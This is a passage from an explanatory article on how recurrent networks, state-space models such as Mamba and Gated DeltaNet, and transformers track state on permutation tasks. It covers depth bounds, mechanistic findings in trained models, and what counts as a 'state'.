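The reason is A, the part of the update that determines how much of the old state survives. In S4, A is the same for every token. In Mamba, A can change between tokens, but it only multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number. The effect of an early input depends on the product of all the later As. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply a long list of numbers, but probably not a long list of arbitrary matrices. Tracking shuffled cups requires matrices because the order of the swaps matters. If a ball starts on the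 left, swapping the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups moves it to the right, but making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to the middle.

Merrill and colleagues describe two changes that remove the limit. One applies a non-linear function to the state at every update, which turns the model into an ordinary recurrent network and makes it hard to process many tokens in parallel during training. The other makes the whole matrix A depend on the current token, so that A can move the contents of one entry of the state to another. Computers can still multiply such matrices in pairs, so training can remain parallel.

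Merrill and colleagues tested models on three tasks with 60 states each: shuffling five objects, shuffling four objects combined with counting, and adding modulo 60. The shuffles included only rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. A recurrent network and a state-space model with the matrix change needed just one layer for every task, even on long sequences. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew on both shuffling tasks. The combined task is solvable, so fixed-depth circuits exist for it. Either these architectures cannot express such a solution or training has trouble finding it.

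A smaller change can also be enough. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent model, multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ at each token (apart from a factor that makes older information fade). Here I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a key of length 1, and β controls how strongly the model writes. For two cups and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix is

[1 − β/2, β/2; β/2, 1 − β/2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With β = 0 the cups keep their contents, with β = 1 each gets the average of the two, and with β = 2 they swap. A model that restricts β to at most 1 can blend the contents but cannot swap them in one update. Researchers describe the wider range as allowing negative eigenvalues, because at β = 2 the matrix reverses the difference between the cups.

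Two 2026 papers support the view that the update rule matters. *Gated DeltaNet-2* reports that a model with the standard range stayed near chance on a permutation-tracking test, while the wider range helped. But all the models it tested had low accuracy with five objects when sequences were four times as long as in training. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* lets entries in the state mix within small groups. With moderately large groups, its model solved all the permutation tasks and matched an LSTM.

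The theoretical limits depend on assumptions about arithmetic. With exact arithmetic, a Gated DeltaNet restricted to β ≤ 1 cannot tell odd from even counts. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that, with rounding, it can do so for some weights. In the paper's experiments, models with this restriction also learned to track variables that increase by a given amount and wrap around, and stayed accurate on sequences up to 250 times longer than in training. On tasks that also swap variables, these models failed on sequences longer than those in training, whereas models with a wider range of β stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length.

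### How much depth a transformer needs

The claim that a transformer's depth must grow with the input may sound worse than it is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to process n inputs to any finite automaton, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 64 inputs this gives 29 layers, and for 262,144 inputs it gives 77. A transformer with 80 layers therefore has enough depth for most practical purposes, at least if it has the right weights. (The paper gives limits of 107 inputs for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80, which follow from the formula only without the rounding.)

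Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how many layers trained transformers needed to track rearrangements of five objects. They fitted the formula d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the longest sequence on which the best model was at least 95 per cent accurate. By this formula, a model with 6 layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and one with 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length requires about five more layers.

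Making the network wider helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2⁴⁹ to reach 310. A transformer can therefore imitate an automaton with little extra depth, but if its depth is fixed, the width it needs soon becomes impossibly large.

A model can get the depth without more weights by repeating the same block of layers, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem. But *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that such loops do not let a model track state indefinitely, because information can pass through only as many layers as the model runs.

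### What trained transformers do

None of these results identifies the procedure inside a trained transformer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects. They considered four possible procedures:

- applying one rearrangement per layer
- finding the whole answer in a fixed number of layers
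- combining rearrangements in pairs
- first working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, then finding the rest of the answer by combining in pairs

To distinguish them, Li and colleagues took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran a model on the altered sequence and, at a chosen layer, restored the activations from the original sequence, from the first position up to a chosen point. If the model then gave the original final answer, the restored positions contained all the information about the first rearrangement that the model still needed.

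Each procedure predicts how many positions they have to restore. For a simplified model that reads eight moves and completes one round per layer, the smallest numbers are:

| Layers completed | One move per layer | Combining in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

A procedure with fixed depth would go from one position to all eight within the same few layers, however long the sequence was.

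In the trained models, the number grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from combining in pairs. Some models also computed early the parity of the swaps, that is, whether their number was odd or even. In these models, restoring the early positions at a middle layer recovered much of the answer but could leave it with the wrong parity. Some of their attention heads focused on rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps. For three objects, the clearest such head did so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested. In models that only combined in pairs, whether for three objects or five, no head did so at more than about 6 per cent. Li and colleagues found no sign of models that applied one move per layer or used a fixed-depth procedure throughout, although such a procedure exists for three objects.

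They caution that a matching pattern is necessary for a procedure but does not prove that the model uses it. Distinguishing the two procedures still helped predict errors. Models that used the odd-or-even step could often get that part of the answer right on sequences too long for them to answer fully. Models that only combined in pairs began to fail on the odd-or-even part and the full answer at the same length, but they generally handled longer sequences.

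The architecture did not determine which procedure a model learned. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each one. Pythia models usually learned the pairwise procedure if they had already been trained on text, but the one with the odd-or-even step if they started from random weights. Training a pretrained Pythia model to predict odd or even before the full task made it switch to that second procedure.

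### Whether there is a state

Engineers define "state" precisely. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a system's current state and its future inputs fully determine its behaviour, however it reached that state. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) explains the word similarly for state space models. By this definition, a variable that holds the state after swap 4 must, together with the remaining swaps, determine every later answer.

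We can test this in the example with the ball by changing one variable. After swap 4, the ball is in the middle. Suppose we change the recurrent network's variable to say "right" and leave everything else alone. The answers from swap 4 onwards are then:

| | Swap 4 | Swap 5 | Swap 6 | Swap 7 | Swap 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | middle | middle | left | right | middle |
| Recurrent network, altered | right | left | middle | middle | right |
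| Combining in pairs, altered | right | middle | left | right | right |

In the recurrent network, every later answer changes to what it would have been if the ball had been on the right. The last row shows the corresponding change in the pairwise scheme. After position 4 has combined swaps 1–4, we alter its record so that it sends the ball to the right. Answers 4 and 8 change, but answers 5, 6 and 7 stay the same because they don't use the altered record. Answer 5 combines swap 1 with swaps 2–5, answer 6 combines swaps 1–2 with 3–6, and answer 7 combines swaps 1–3 with 4–7. Answers 4 and 5 are now inconsistent, because swap 5 exchanges left and right and so cannot take a ball from the right to the middle.

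The difference between the two systems appears only when we change the record and look at the intermediate answers. Reading the variables without changing them would not reveal it, because in both systems a researcher could find the ball's position after swap 4 in the record at position 4. Checking only the final answer would not reveal it either, because that answer changes to "right" in both. These predictions follow from the idealised rule for combining in pairs, but Li and colleagues tracked the effect on the final answer, and their trained models may contain several overlapping versions of the scheme.

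The word "state" could apply to all the transformer's records of the first four tokens, in every layer, because together they determine the later answers. But these records grow with every token, and two sequences that leave the ball in the same place produce different records. Calling the records a state is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that the transformer stores the ball's position in a variable and updates it.

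"Tracks the state" describes both systems if it means that they give the right state after every swap. "Updates its state" describes only the recurrent network's procedure. This counts against the claim that low overhead justifies shared concepts. The pairwise scheme needs only three rounds to reproduce the result of eight updates, but none of its variables corresponds to the one the recurrent network updates.

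### Writing out the steps

A transformer can also work one step at a time by writing the state after each swap into its own text. It writes "middle", reads that word together with the next swap, writes "right", and so on. The model runs through all its layers again for each new word, so the number of computation steps can grow with the sequence even though the number of layers stays fixed.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, with a bias that made attention favour recent tokens. On the light switch, these models stayed perfectly accurate with unusual proportions of toggles and with longer sequences. The bias matters because the original inputs are still in the text, and without the bias a model might compute its answers from those inputs instead of from the states it has written. A researcher could test whether a model uses its written states by changing a "middle" to "right"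 and letting the model continue. If the later answers follow the altered word, that word is serving as the state, and "updates its state" is a good description of the transformer together with its text. If they don't, the written steps do not explain how the model gets its answers.

This method loses most of the shortcut's speed. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes out is proportional to log n, so a short summary of a long shuffle is not enough to track five cups. Models that can write out steps can still fail in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They did well on tasks that only gave variables new values, but when variables changed by a given amount or swapped values, accuracy fell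 to chance on inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Which models belong together

The models fall into different groups depending on what we compare:

| | Memory grows with the text | Layers needed for five cups | Has a fixed-size state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | No | Fixed | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 | No | Fixed | Yes |
| Mamba | No | Grow with the sequence | Yes |
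| Transformer | Yes | Grow with the sequence | No |
| Transformer that writes each state | Yes | Fixed | Yes, if it relies on what it wrote |

Mamba resembles the LSTM in how much text it can copy, but it resembles the transformer in how many layers it needs to track a shuffle. A researcher who relied on the name "recurrent" would wrongly expect Mamba to track five shuffled cups as easily as an LSTM does.

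Mamba has a state in the engineer's sense, even though it shares the transformers' limit. If we replaced everything it carries forward after swap 4, including the few recent tokens in its short convolutions, all its later answers would depend on the replacement. Merrill and colleagues use the word "illusion" for the idea that this state lets Mamba track any finite automaton. Their experiments measured how many layers each model needed, so they do not show whether Mamba combines swaps in pairs as the transformers do.

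Models that can track five cups still differ on other versions of the task. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tracking into computer code that occasionally prints the values of its variables. Linear recurrent networks with a suitable update rule did very well, and transformers still failed. But when some of the actions were hidden, so that a model had to track several possible states until the next state was revealed, the linear networks could do worse than non-linear ones.
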